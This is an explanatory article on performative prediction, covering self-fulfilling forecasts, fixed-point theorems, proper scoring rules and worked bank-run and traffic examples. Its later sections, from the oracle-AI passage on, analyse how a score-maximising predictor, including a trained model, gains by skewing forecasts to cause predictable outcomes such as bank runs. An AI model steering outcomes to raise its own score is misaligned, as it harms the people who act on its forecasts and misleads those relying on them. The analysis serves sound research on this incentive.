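# Fixed-point seeking in predictive models: when a predictor favours forecasts that its own influence makes true

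## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Fixed-point seeking is the tendency of a predictor to favour forecasts that come true because of its own influence. The predictor may be an economist, a polling firm or a machine-learning model. Its influence arises because people see the forecast and act on it while the outcome is still open. A lender whose model predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. A school whose model predicts that a pupil is unlikely to graduate may spend extra money on that pupil, which makes graduation more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) introduces the subject with both cases and a more familiar one, in which drivers leaving a concert all take the road that the navigation system ranks fastest, and the road jams.

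Researchers call such forecasts *performative*, a term from the philosophy of language for sentences such as "I apologise" that perform an act rather than report one. Machine learning had no formal theory of them until 2020. By then, economists and sociologists had been debating them for most of a century, and economists had been the first to see that the fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, applies to such forecasts.

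### A forecast of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper prints, each morning, the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and depositors read it before deciding whether to withdraw their savings. If the paper prints 10%, most leave their savings alone. If it prints 90%, many withdraw them, and a bank that could easily have covered an ordinary day's withdrawals may be unable to cover that day's. The true probability of a run therefore depends on the probability the paper prints.

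The rule that connects the two is the *response function*, f: once the paper has announced p, the run has probability f(p). Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a worked example for exactly this case:

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the paper prints a forecast of 0.3, the brackets are 0.2, −0.3 and −0.6. Their product is 0.036, and 1.5 times that is 0.054, so the true probability of a run is 0.3 − 0.054 = 0.246 and the forecast is too high. Printing 0.246 instead would not fix the error, because the lower forecast calms depositors further and the true probability drops to about 0.195. A forecast of 0.8 is too low, since f(0.8) is 0.821.

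A *fixed point*, or self-consistent forecast, is a p for which f(p) = p. It is still accurate after people have reacted to it. In the bank-run function, everything after the first p is a correction, which is zero only when one of the brackets is zero. This happens at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The paper can therefore print 10%, 60% or 90% for the same bank on the same morning and be right. For the depositors, the lowest forecast means a run on one such morning in ten, and the highest means a run on nine. Accuracy alone is not enough to select one of the three. Which of them earns the best score and which a training process would reach are separate questions.

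Oesterheld and colleagues take fixed points as their standard of honesty so that readers can plan around a forecast. Readers can do this when the gap between the forecast p and the resulting probability f(p) is zero or small, but if the gap could be any size, a reader who sees "30%" learns nothing about how likely the event now is. Oesterheld and colleagues also note that one might want more than this from a forecaster, since some fixed points have much worse outcomes than others.

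Publishing a *self-fulfilling* forecast pushes the outcome towards it, while publishing a *self-defeating* forecast pushes the outcome away. The standard examples are bank runs and traffic, respectively. A forecast can be accurate even when its influence is self-defeating. Suppose the chance of a jam on the road out of the concert is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, where p is the chance announced by the navigation system. If the system announces 0%, drivers take the road and the chance of a jam is 90%. If it announces 100%, drivers stay away and the chance falls to 40%. An announcement of 60% is exactly right, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Usage varies, however. Oesterheld and colleagues use "self-fulfilling" as a synonym for "fixed point", which would make the 60% forecast self-fulfilling even though drivers react against it.

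### Why a self-consistent forecast exists

These examples have fixed points because f is continuous, and any continuous f that maps forecasts to probabilities has at least one. A graph of f shows why. The horizontal axis is the announced forecast, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the probability that results, so forecast and result are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal because no probability is below 0, and ends on the right edge, at or below the diagonal because no probability exceeds 1. Since the graph has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, credit this picture to the American social scientist Herbert Simon. For the bank, the graph starts at a height of 0.081, ends at 0.946, and meets the diagonal three times.

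With two outcomes, this follows from the intermediate value theorem applied to f(p) − p. *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem* extends the result to any finite number of outcomes. A forecast over three outcomes is a list of three probabilities that add up to one, and all such lists form a solid triangle. Four outcomes give a solid tetrahedron, and so on. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous function from such a shape into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. So if f is continuous, some forecast is self-consistent, whether the public tends to follow forecasts or defy them.

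That argument depends on continuity. Suppose all the drivers share one threshold. If the announced chance of a jam is below 50%, they take the road and the probability of a jam is 90%. If it is 50% or higher, they avoid the road and the probability is 20%. The graph then jumps over the diagonal at 50%. Any announcement below 50% is too low and any other is too high, so no forecast is correct.

Even when a fixed point exists, it may not be the only one. The *Lipschitz constant* of f, written L, is the most that f(p) can move per unit of movement in p. It measures how strongly forecasts affect outcomes, and with two outcomes it is the steepest slope of the graph. By *Banach's fixed-point theorem*, there is exactly one fixed point if L is below 1. There cannot be two, because f would leave both where they are, but a function with L below 1 always brings two points closer together.

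Banach's theorem also gives a way to find the fixed point, which is to announce any probability, see what probability results, announce that one, and repeat. On the concert road L is 0.5. Starting from an announcement of 1, the sequence runs 0.4, 0.7, 0.55, 0.625, overshooting 0.6 each time but halving its distance from it. The bank-run function has a steepest slope of about 1.25, at a forecast a little above one half, so the theorem does not apply and the function can have three fixed points. A large L does not guarantee more than one fixed point, because a steeply falling graph also has a large L and can cross the diagonal only once.

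### From Morgenstern to Simon

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, gave the first well-known statement of the problem in his 1928 thesis. He argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument, any forecast published with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome and so invalidates the forecast. Morgenstern compared this to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each man's guess about the other's next move gives the other a reason to change it.

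Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite danger in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that evokes behaviour which makes it true. His parable, set in 1932, concerns the Last National Bank, which is flourishing until a rumour of insolvency spreads one Wednesday. Depositors queue, the queue alarms other depositors, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent. Merton remarks that this happens only in human affairs, whereas predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. In a footnote, he called the self-defeating kind the "suicidal prophecy".

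In Merton's account, the person who spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof of having been right, a result Merton called a "reign of error". In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Biggs (2011) makes this error part of the definition, so that some of the people involved must think the belief merely reflected the outcome when it in fact caused it. Biggs also relaxes Merton's requirement that the belief start out false. Sometimes there is no fact of the matter before anyone acts, and the belief is then better described as *arbitrary*, meaning that a different belief would have created a different reality. The newspaper's forecast is arbitrary in this sense. A printed forecast of 90% is never false, and the runs that follow bear it out, but a forecast of 10% would have held up just as well.

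Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Simon replied to Morgenstern in two papers in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about market prices. Simon wrote about elections, in which a published poll may draw voters to the leader (the bandwagon effect) or to the trailing candidate (the underdog effect). He had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a *private* prediction, which nobody hears and which therefore changes nothing, from a *public* one. Both papers concluded that a public prediction could alter events and still come true. If the outcome is a continuous function of the published prediction and its values stay within bounds, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one prediction will still be correct once published. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded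 that the serious difficulties of social prediction are the ones that private prediction already faces.

That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The theorem shows that a correct public forecast exists, but Perdomo observes that neither paper explains how anyone would find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast, because a half-believed forecast has a different fixed point from a fully believed one. Palacio-Vera also describes a 1964 extension of the price model to farm goods, in which the market price settles down if the public forecast is exactly right and the market is stable to begin with, but never reaches equilibrium if the forecast is even slightly wrong.

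Palacio-Vera's own model suggests that the effect of a public forecast depends largely on its audience. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding traffic, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a panic. When everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster completely, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not, because the forecaster's credibility brings about the predicted outcome.

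The continuity assumption has also drawn objections. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the sociologist Richard Henshel's 1995 work for the view that the theorem rarely applies, because smooth reaction functions are so unlike real social behaviour. One objection is that a vote share cannot vary continuously because voters come in whole numbers. This seems a weak objection for a large electorate, where the steps are tiny and a forecast can be right to within one of them. Thresholds that many people share, as on the concert road, are a more serious problem. Perdomo has since shown that continuity is unnecessary if the forecaster may randomise and outcomes stay within a fixed range. The guarantee then concerns averages over many forecasts, and Perdomo also shows that forecasts can meet it and still be of very little use.

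The 1954 result contributed to the theory of *rational expectations*. John Muth's 1961 paper on the theory proposed that people's expectations agree, on average, with the predictions of the relevant economic theory. According to a passage quoted by Hoover and Young (2013) in *Rational Expectations*, a public prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense should therefore have almost no effect on the economy unless it rests on inside information, since it tells people only what they already expect. Modigliani and Simon both had a low opinion of rational expectations. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later showed that the existence result can fail in a general model of exchange under uncertainty. Even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

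These authors assumed a forecaster who aims at the truth, and asked whether a forecast could still be true once published. They did not ask whether a forecaster would want to publish a fixed point. A forecaster who works for a score, as a machine-learning model in effect does, raises a different problem, which starts with how people score forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

A *scoring rule* gives a forecast p a number S(p, i) once outcome i has occurred, and higher is better. Suppose a weather forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and the forecast does not affect the weather. An obvious rule is to score the forecast by the probability it gave to whatever happened. This rewards exaggeration, because an honest 70% scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a dishonest 100% scores 0.7.

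A *proper* scoring rule removes that reward. Write S(p, q) for the expected score of announcing p when the outcome follows the probabilities q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) is at least as large as S(p, q) for every p and q, and *strictly* proper if it is larger whenever p differs from q, so that reporting one's true belief is the only best report. Two strictly proper rules recur throughout this subject:

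- The *quadratic* score is twice the probability given to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the announced probabilities. It is a rescaled form of the Brier score familiar from weather forecasting.
- The *logarithmic* score is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

For the forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain, they work out as follows, with natural logarithms:

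| Announced chance of rain | Quadratic score if it rains | Quadratic score if it stays dry | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 | −0.611 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 | −0.765 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | minus infinity |

The honest report scores best in both expected-score columns. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty depends on the size of the error but not its direction. With two outcomes, the expected loss from misreporting is twice the square of the gap between report and belief, so 50% and 90% tie because they are equally far from the belief. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for misplaced certainty has no upper limit.

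Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss on which developers train large language models. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment in a text, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that follows. A language model in pretraining is therefore a forecaster under a strictly proper scoring rule.

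The same rules look like a natural objective for *oracle AI*, a proposed kind of AI system that does nothing except answer questions or make forecasts. Its advocates hope that it would be safer than a system that pursues its own goals, and still useful. But people consult an oracle to act on its answer, and the guarantee behind a proper scoring rule holds only if the answer doesn't affect the outcome. Once readers respond, the expected score of a forecast p is S(p, f(p)). Because the forecast now influences the outcome, the system can score better either by describing the outcome more accurately or by making it easier to predict.

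## Which self-consistent forecast earns the highest score

The newspaper in the bank-run example can print 10%, 60% or 90% and be right each time. Suppose a predictor supplies the forecast and picks whichever of the three has the highest expected score. (The best forecast overall is usually not a fixed point, but comparing only fixed points isolates one of the predictor's two incentives.) Since all three are right, any difference in expected score must be due to something other than accuracy.

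### A scoring rule as a curve

Let p be the probability of a run that the paper prints and q the true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove that, apart from some technical exceptions, every strictly proper scoring rule has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

Here G is a *strictly convex* function, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the graph, and g(p) is the slope of G at p. Conversely, any such G gives a strictly proper rule. John McCarthy published an early version of the theorem in 1956, and Leonard Savage published another in 1971.

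The formula can be shown on a graph of G over the probabilities from 0 to 1. A forecaster who prints p selects the straight line that touches the curve at p. The line's height at 1 is the payment if a run occurs, its height at 0 is the payment if none does, and its height at any q in between is the expected payment when the true probability is q.

For the quadratic score, G(p) is p² + (1 − p)² and its slope is 4p − 2. At p = 0.7 the curve has height 0.58 and slope 0.8, so the tangent line reaches 0.82 at p = 1 and 0.02 at p = 0. These are the scores that the forecaster who announced a 70% chance of rain gets if it rains and if it doesn't. Honest forecasts maximise the expected score because a convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, so the highest tangent line at any q is the one that touches the curve there.

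When the forecast influences the outcome, q is f(p). At a fixed point f(p) equals p, so the bracket is zero and the expected score is G(p). Ranking the fixed points therefore only requires comparing the values of G at those points. The response function f determines which forecasts are fixed points but does not otherwise affect their ranking.

### Why the middle forecast loses

Under the quadratic rule, a printed forecast of 60% earns 0.68 if a run occurs and 0.28 if none does, so its expected score is 0.52 when the true probability is also 60%. If the true probability rises to 90% while the printed forecast stays at 60%, the expected score rises to 0.64, because a run earns a higher score than no run and is now more likely. The quadratic rule is strictly proper, so correcting the forecast to the true probability always raises the expected score, in this case to 0.82.

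The same two steps prove a general result. Take any fixed point p between 0 and 1, and suppose that, with p in print, the rule pays at least as much for a run as for no run. For any higher fixed point p′,

S(p′, p′) > S(p, p′) ≥ S(p, p)

The first inequality is the step in which the forecaster corrects the report, and the second is the step in which the higher-scoring outcome becomes more likely. If the rule gives a better score for no run, the argument applies to lower fixed points instead. So for any fixed point, either all the higher ones or all the lower ones get a better score.

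A fixed point on the other side of 50% can also score higher. Under the quadratic rule, a self-consistent forecast of 10% has a higher expected score than one of 60%. If the event's probability falls from 60% to 10% while the forecast stays at 60%, the expected score drops by 0.20, but moving the forecast to 10% then raises it by 0.50. A fixed point at 45% would score slightly lower than the one at 60%, with 0.505 against 0.52.

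So the best-scoring fixed point is always the highest or the lowest one. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as a strong incentive that is distinct from honesty but compatible with it. If the only fixed points were 45%, 50% and 55%, the best-scoring one would be 45% or 55%, which is still a very uncertain forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for more than two outcomes, a fixed point that is a weighted average of other fixed points scores lower than at least one of them. Suppose a newspaper forecasts three outcomes: no run, a run that the bank survives, and a failure. Suppose also that one fixed point gives each outcome a third, and that three others each give 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the remaining two. The even forecast is the average of the other three. It earns 0.33 under the quadratic rule, and each of the others earns 0.66.

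### Symmetric rules and a bonus for bank runs

A scoring rule is *symmetric* if swapping the names of the outcomes doesn't change the scores. For example, a 70% forecast of a run earns the same score when the run happens as a 70% forecast of no run earns when it doesn't. The quadratic and logarithmic rules are both symmetric. With two outcomes, the curve G then has the same height at p and 1 − p, so the more confident of two fixed points always earns the higher score. Suppose the fixed points are 60% and 90%. G is equally high at 10% and 90%, and because it is strictly convex, it must be lower at 60%, which lies between them.

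The ranking depends on the curve G. The last two columns of the table use G = p² and G = (1 − p)², which also give strictly proper rules.

| Printed chance of a run | Quadratic | Logarithmic | G = p² | G = (1 − p)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | −0.325 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.52 | −0.673 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.82 | −0.325 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The predictor forecasts 90% under G = p² and 10% under G = (1 − p)², so the choice of scoring rule determines whether the bank is likely to fail. Under the symmetric rules these two forecasts tie, but only because they are equally far from 50%. If the depositors' reactions put the top fixed point at 92% instead, that forecast would earn 0.853 under the quadratic rule and the predictor would choose it, making a run likely.

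No strictly proper scoring rule would select 60%. It lies between the other two self-consistent forecasts, and at least one of them always scores higher because the curve of expected scores is convex.

The rule G = p² is closely related to the quadratic score. It is half the quadratic score, plus half a point if a run occurs or minus half a point if none does. Gneiting and Raftery note that a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper when you add a payment that depends only on the outcome. A forecaster with no influence over the outcome can't affect this payment and so ignores it, but one with influence can earn the bonus by causing runs. Since the quadratic score gives forecasts of 10% and 90% the same score, even a tiny bonus breaks the tie. Adding a hundredth of a point for each run makes the score 0.829 for 90% and 0.821 for 10%.

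### A preference that nobody chose

The two asymmetric rules in the table punish errors identically. Under either, a forecaster who reports p when the true probability is q loses (q − p)² on average, half the loss under the quadratic rule. If a developer trained a model on a fixed set of past outcomes, G = p² and G = (1 − p)² would give the same result, because the difference between them depends only on those outcomes. The developer could not tell from the usual reasons for picking a scoring rule that one favours bank runs and the other disfavours them.

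The omission goes back to the start of the theory. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. Under that assumption the forecaster has to take the height of G as given, but when the forecaster can influence the event, the height of G ranks the possible worlds.

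Comparing the forecasts with what happened would not reveal this preference either, because runs do occur about 90% of the time when the published forecast is 90%. The forecast is honest, but the predictor chose it for its effect on the bank.

Meteorologists met a milder version of this problem. Gneiting and Raftery explain that average scores from different places or seasons combine the forecaster's skill with the predictability of the weather. Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, observed that the scoring rules then in use were always symmetric, giving an honest forecaster the lowest expected score at a probability of one half. He proposed a family of asymmetric rules as better measures of skill and applied one to a large set of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service. For rain, the problem is one of fair comparison, because a rain forecaster, unlike a forecaster of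 bank runs, cannot make the outcome easier to predict.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, favours symmetric rules because they spare the designer from specifying preferences over every outcome, which is notoriously difficult. A symmetric rule does not score a run higher just for being a run, but it still scores a predictable morning higher than an unpredictable one, so it is neutral between outcomes only in a limited sense.

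### Do such predictors minimise entropy?

A score-maximising predictor is often said to minimise *entropy*, the standard measure of how uncertain a probability distribution is. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The claim is exactly right for the logarithmic rule, because G is minus the entropy. With two outcomes, it is also right for every other symmetric rule, because the score and the entropy both depend only on how far the forecast is from one half.

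Under an asymmetric rule, the more extreme forecast does not always earn the higher expected score. If the fixed points were 5% and 50%, a predictor under G = p² would earn 0.0025 at 5% and 0.25 at 50%. It would therefore prefer the 50% forecast, which has the highest possible entropy, to the 5% forecast, which makes a quiet morning nearly certain. Hudson writes that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores to more extreme distributions, but this example shows that the claim should be limited to symmetric rules.

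With three outcomes, even a symmetric scoring rule can favour a fixed point that does not have the lowest entropy. Compare a fixed point with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% to one with 70%, 15% and 15%. The quadratic rule gives the first a score of 0.5 and the second 0.535, whereas the logarithmic rule gives them −0.693 and −0.819. The quadratic predictor therefore picks the forecast with more entropy. Statisticians also use generalised entropies, which define a separate entropy for each rule as minus its own G. Under that definition the predictor does minimise entropy, but this means only that it maximises its score. Whether a more predictable world is also more dangerous depends on what the predictable outcomes are.

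### Paying the same for every fixed point

A scoring rule that gave every fixed point the same score, whatever the response function, would remove the predictor's reason to push the bank in either direction, but it would also remove its reason to be accurate. Under such a rule, the curve G would be flat at some height c. The line for a forecast p between 0 and 1 would have height c at q = p, and strict properness would require it to be lower than c everywhere else. This is impossible, because a straight line that falls on one side of p rises on the other. The line can stay at or below c only if it is flat, so the rule would give every such forecast a score of c, whatever happens.

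A designer who knows where the fixed points are can do slightly better. Adding 0.6 to the quadratic score for each run gives the 10% and 60% forecasts the same score, 0.88. But the 90% forecast then scores 1.36, and no adjustment can make all three scores equal, because a strictly convex curve never reaches the same height at three points.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary and using an audit to encourage honesty. The audit imposes a penalty whose expected size grows with the distance between the forecast and the truth. This could suit a human expert whose documents can be subpoenaed, but Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. The audit also defines the truth differently, as the probability that would have held without the forecast. In one of Chan's models, confident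 election forecasts keep the favourite's supporters at home. If the favourite's chance was 90% beforehand, publishing 90% reduces it to about 64%, so the forecast passes the audit but is badly wrong by election day.

Boeken and colleagues keep the reward for accuracy and remove only the part that varies between fixed points. They start from the Brier score, written as a loss, whose expected value splits into two terms:

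(f(p) − p)² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The expected score has two parts, the forecaster's error and the unpredictability of the outcome. At the three fixed points of the bank-run function the error is zero, so their scores differ only because the unpredictability is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Boeken and colleagues propose penalising only the error, so that the expected penalty is zero for every correct forecast and positive for every incorrect one.

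No ordinary scoring rule can do this, because one morning's outcome does not show how unpredictable that morning was. Two or more outcomes under the same forecast are enough for an estimate that is right on average. Suppose the paper prints 60% on two comparable mornings. The formula that Boeken and colleagues give for the charge yields 0.16 if there are runs on both mornings, 0.36 if there are no runs, and −0.24 if there is a run on only one morning. When the true probability is 60%, these cases have probabilities of 0.36, 0.16 and 0.48, so the average charge is zero. The average is also zero for a correct forecast of 10% or 90%. The method needs comparable mornings, which may be hard to find for something as rare as a bank run.

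Hudson equalises rewards in another way, by scoring rival predictors against each other so that each has an expected score of zero in equilibrium. But equal rewards alone do not make the newspaper print 10%. A predictor that happened to find 90% first would gain nothing by switching, because all three forecasts earn the same reward.

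## Why the highest-scoring forecast is usually not self-consistent

So far the bank-run predictor has had to choose among 10%, 60% and 90%, the three forecasts that come true, but a scoring rule doesn't require this. If the predictor can give any probability, the forecast with the highest expected quadratic score is 100%. A run then has a probability of 94.6%, so the forecast is more than five percentage points too high, yet its expected score is 0.892, compared with 0.82 for the self-consistent forecast of 90%. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 100% carries an unlimited penalty if no run happens, so the best forecast is about 97%, with a true probability of about 94%.

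In both cases the predictor gives up some accuracy to make the outcome more predictable. This happens even when only one self-consistent forecast exists, so removing the choice between fixed points would not solve the problem.

### A forecast that overshoots

Suppose the public's reaction is a straight line:

f(p) = p* + α(p − p*)

The only fixed point is p*, and the slope α is the fraction of a forecast's deviation from p* that carries over to the true probability. If α is 0.25, a forecast ten points above p* raises the true probability to two and a half points above p*. This influence is weak, and repeated announcements would converge to p* by Banach's theorem.

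If the fixed point p* is 60%, a predictor that reports 60% is exactly right and has an expected quadratic score of 0.52. Reporting 65% raises the true probability to 61.25%. This makes the event slightly more predictable, so an accurate forecast of it would have an expected score of 0.5253. The error in the 65% report lowers that by 0.0028, to 0.5225, which is still higher than 0.52. The table gives the best report for several fixed points, all with α = 0.25.

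| Self-consistent forecast | Best report | Resulting probability | Error | Score of the honest report | Score of the best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 65% | 61.25% | 3.75 points | 0.52 | 0.5225 |
| 70% | 80% | 72.5% | 7.5 points | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 95% | 83.75% | 11.25 points | 0.68 | 0.7025 |
| 90% | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 0.82 | 0.85 |

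In the first four rows the error is α(p − 0.5), where p is the printed forecast, so it grows as the forecast moves away from one half. In the last row the predictor would overshoot further, but a probability can't exceed 100%.

When the public defies forecasts, the error goes the other way. On the road out of the concert, the chance of a jam was f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, and the accurate announcement was 60%. The navigation system scores higher by announcing 57.5%, which leads a few more drivers to take the road and raises the chance of a jam to 61.25%. Understating the chance of a jam improves the score because it makes a jam more likely and therefore easier to predict.

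### The trader with a stake in the outcome

A scoring rule works like a market in securities that each pay one point if a bank run occurs and nothing otherwise. Under the quadratic rule, reporting a probability above 50% is like buying every security priced between 0.50 and that probability. A trader who can't influence the bank stops buying when the price reaches the true probability, because any further purchase would lose points on average.

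In the example with p* = 60%, a trader who can influence the bank has a reason to keep buying past a price of 0.60. At that price, the trader owns 0.4 of a security. Raising the price to 0.65 takes another 0.2, bought at an average price of 0.625. These purchases raise the probability of a run to 61.25%, so the new securities are worth only 0.6125 each, and the trader loses 0.0025 on them. But the 0.4 already owned rises in value by 0.0125 per security, a gain of 0.005. The net profit of 0.0025 is exactly the difference between the two scores, 0.5225 and 0.52.

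The general condition follows the same reasoning. The expected score of a forecast p is G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p), where G is the curve of honest scores and g is its slope. Differentiating gives four terms, two of which cancel, and what remains is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p) g(p)

In the market, g(p) is the number of securities the trader holds at price p, and g′(p) measures how many are on offer at that price. The first term, the *accuracy* term, is the gain or loss on new purchases, and it always pushes the forecast towards the truth. The second, the *influence* term, is the change in the true probability multiplied by the trader's existing stake in a run. A stop-gradient, explained in the next section, drops the influence term.

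At the best forecast the two terms cancel, provided that the forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1. Rearranging gives the error:

p − f(p) = f′(p) g(p) / g′(p)

For the quadratic rule, g(p)/g′(p) is p − 0.5. With a straight-line reaction f′(p) is α, and the formula from the table follows.

### When the two terms vanish together

At a fixed point the accuracy term is zero, so a fixed point can be the best forecast only if the influence term is also zero. This requires one of two coincidences: either f′(p) is zero, so a small change in the forecast would not move the outcome, or g(p) is zero, so the forecaster gets the same score whether or not the run occurs. Since g always increases, it can be zero at only one forecast, which is 50% for a symmetric scoring rule.

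Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such coincidences have probability zero if the response function is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution. With two outcomes, a coincidence requires the graph of f to meet the diagonal exactly where the graph is flat or at the one point where g is zero. A random smooth curve can meet the diagonal in many places, but the probability that it does so at such a point is zero, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly one half.

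The theorem doesn't determine how large the error will be, and it covers only forecasts strictly between 0 and 1. If a printed forecast of 100% made a run certain, it would be a fixed point with the highest possible quadratic score. So a predictor with enough influence can be perfectly accurate by forecasting an outcome with certainty and thereby causing it.

For every strictly proper scoring rule and every p* strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues also construct a response function f whose only fixed point is p*, but under which some other report scores higher. The construction starts with a public that believes every forecast, so that f(p) = p and the event's probability always equals the forecast. The expected score is then a strictly convex function of the forecast. Such a function has no interior maximum, so some forecast scores higher than p*. If the public is very slightly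 less credulous, f has a slope just below 1 and p* becomes the only fixed point, but the scores barely change and the other forecast still scores higher. With p* at 60% and a slope of 0.99, a forecast of 100% makes the event 99.6% likely and scores 0.992 under the quadratic rule, while the honest forecast of 60% scores 0.52.

If a forecaster has no influence on the outcome, only a strictly proper scoring rule ensures that honesty alone earns the best expected score. But strictly proper rules don't guarantee honesty from a forecaster whose forecasts can affect the outcome, so no ordinary scoring rule guarantees it in both cases.

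Boeken and colleagues show that the problem remains even with *conditional* forecasts, which give a separate probability for each way people might respond. In their example, adapted from work on decision markets, a decision-maker takes whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The first action would succeed half the time and the second a quarter of the time. An honest forecaster steers the decision-maker to the first and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who claims that the first has only a 20% chance steers the decision-maker to the second, forecasts its 25% chance correctly, and expects a penalty of about 0.19. This halves the decision-maker's chance of success, and because nobody takes the first action, no outcome reveals that its forecast was false.

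In that example, the forecast for the chosen action is at least correct. Boeken and colleagues prove that under almost any ordinary scoring rule, there are situations in which even the forecast for the chosen action is wrong. Their proof requires a rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event can outscore a perfect forecast of a hard one, which is true of all the standard rules. They then suppose that people bring about the easy situation only when they read one particular false forecast. This behaviour is contrived, so the theorem rules out a universal guarantee but doesn't show that the failure is common.

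### How large the error can be

The equation for the error also limits its size. With two outcomes, the error of the best forecast is at most

L × |g(p)| / g′(p)

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of f, which measures the strength of the forecast's influence. The size of g(p) is the forecaster's stake, the difference between its score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't. The derivative g′(p) measures how sharply the rule penalises a small misreport. A large error therefore requires a strong influence, a large stake and a weak penalty.

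The quadratic rule limits the error to L/2, and the limit is loosest for forecasts near 0% and 100%. The logarithmic rule limits it to about 0.22 L, and the limit is loosest for forecasts near 18% and 82%. At L = 0.25, the quadratic rule allows errors of up to 12.5 percentage points and the logarithmic rule up to 5.6. The logarithmic rule allows smaller errors at the extremes because its penalty for misplaced confidence grows faster there than the stake does.

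For any number of outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove two general bounds:

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L · L_G / γ

‖p − p*‖ ≤ L · L_G / ((1 − L) γ)

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities. With two outcomes, this distance is about 1.41 times the difference in either outcome's probability. L_G is the steepest slope of G, which sets the largest stake the rule can create. γ is the smallest curvature of G, which sets the weakest penalty. The first bound limits how far the forecast can be from the truth, and the second limits how far it can be from the fixed point. The second bound holds only when L is below 1.

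The factor 1 − L comes from the triangle inequality. The distance from the best forecast p to the fixed point is at most the forecast's error plus the distance from f(p) to the fixed point. Because f multiplies any distance by at most L, the second distance is at most L times the first. The error is therefore at least 1 − L times the distance from p to the fixed point.

As L approaches 1, the second bound becomes useless, and no better one exists. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with a response function that rises at a slope just below 1 and then levels off. We can use a mirror image of their function for the bank example. Suppose that any forecast up to 20% leaves the chance of a run at 20%, and that each further point in the forecast adds 0.97 of a point to that chance. The only self-consistent forecast is 20%, which earns 0.68 under the quadratic rule. The best report is 100%, which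 makes a run 97.6% likely and earns 0.952. This report is 80 points from the fixed point, although it is only 2.4 points from the resulting chance of a run.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a precaution for predictors that report fixed points, which is to consult them only where a single, desirable fixed point exists. This precaution can fail badly with a score-maximising predictor, which could cause a run even if the only fixed point is a safe one at 20%.

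### Errors in simulated cases

Oesterheld and colleagues computed the highest-scoring forecasts under the quadratic rule for many response functions to see how inaccurate they might be. For two outcomes, they used the straight-line reaction from the first table and varied both its fixed point and its slope from 0 to 1. For slopes up to 0.5, the largest error they found equals the theoretical limit of L/2, so that limit is the tightest possible for the quadratic rule.

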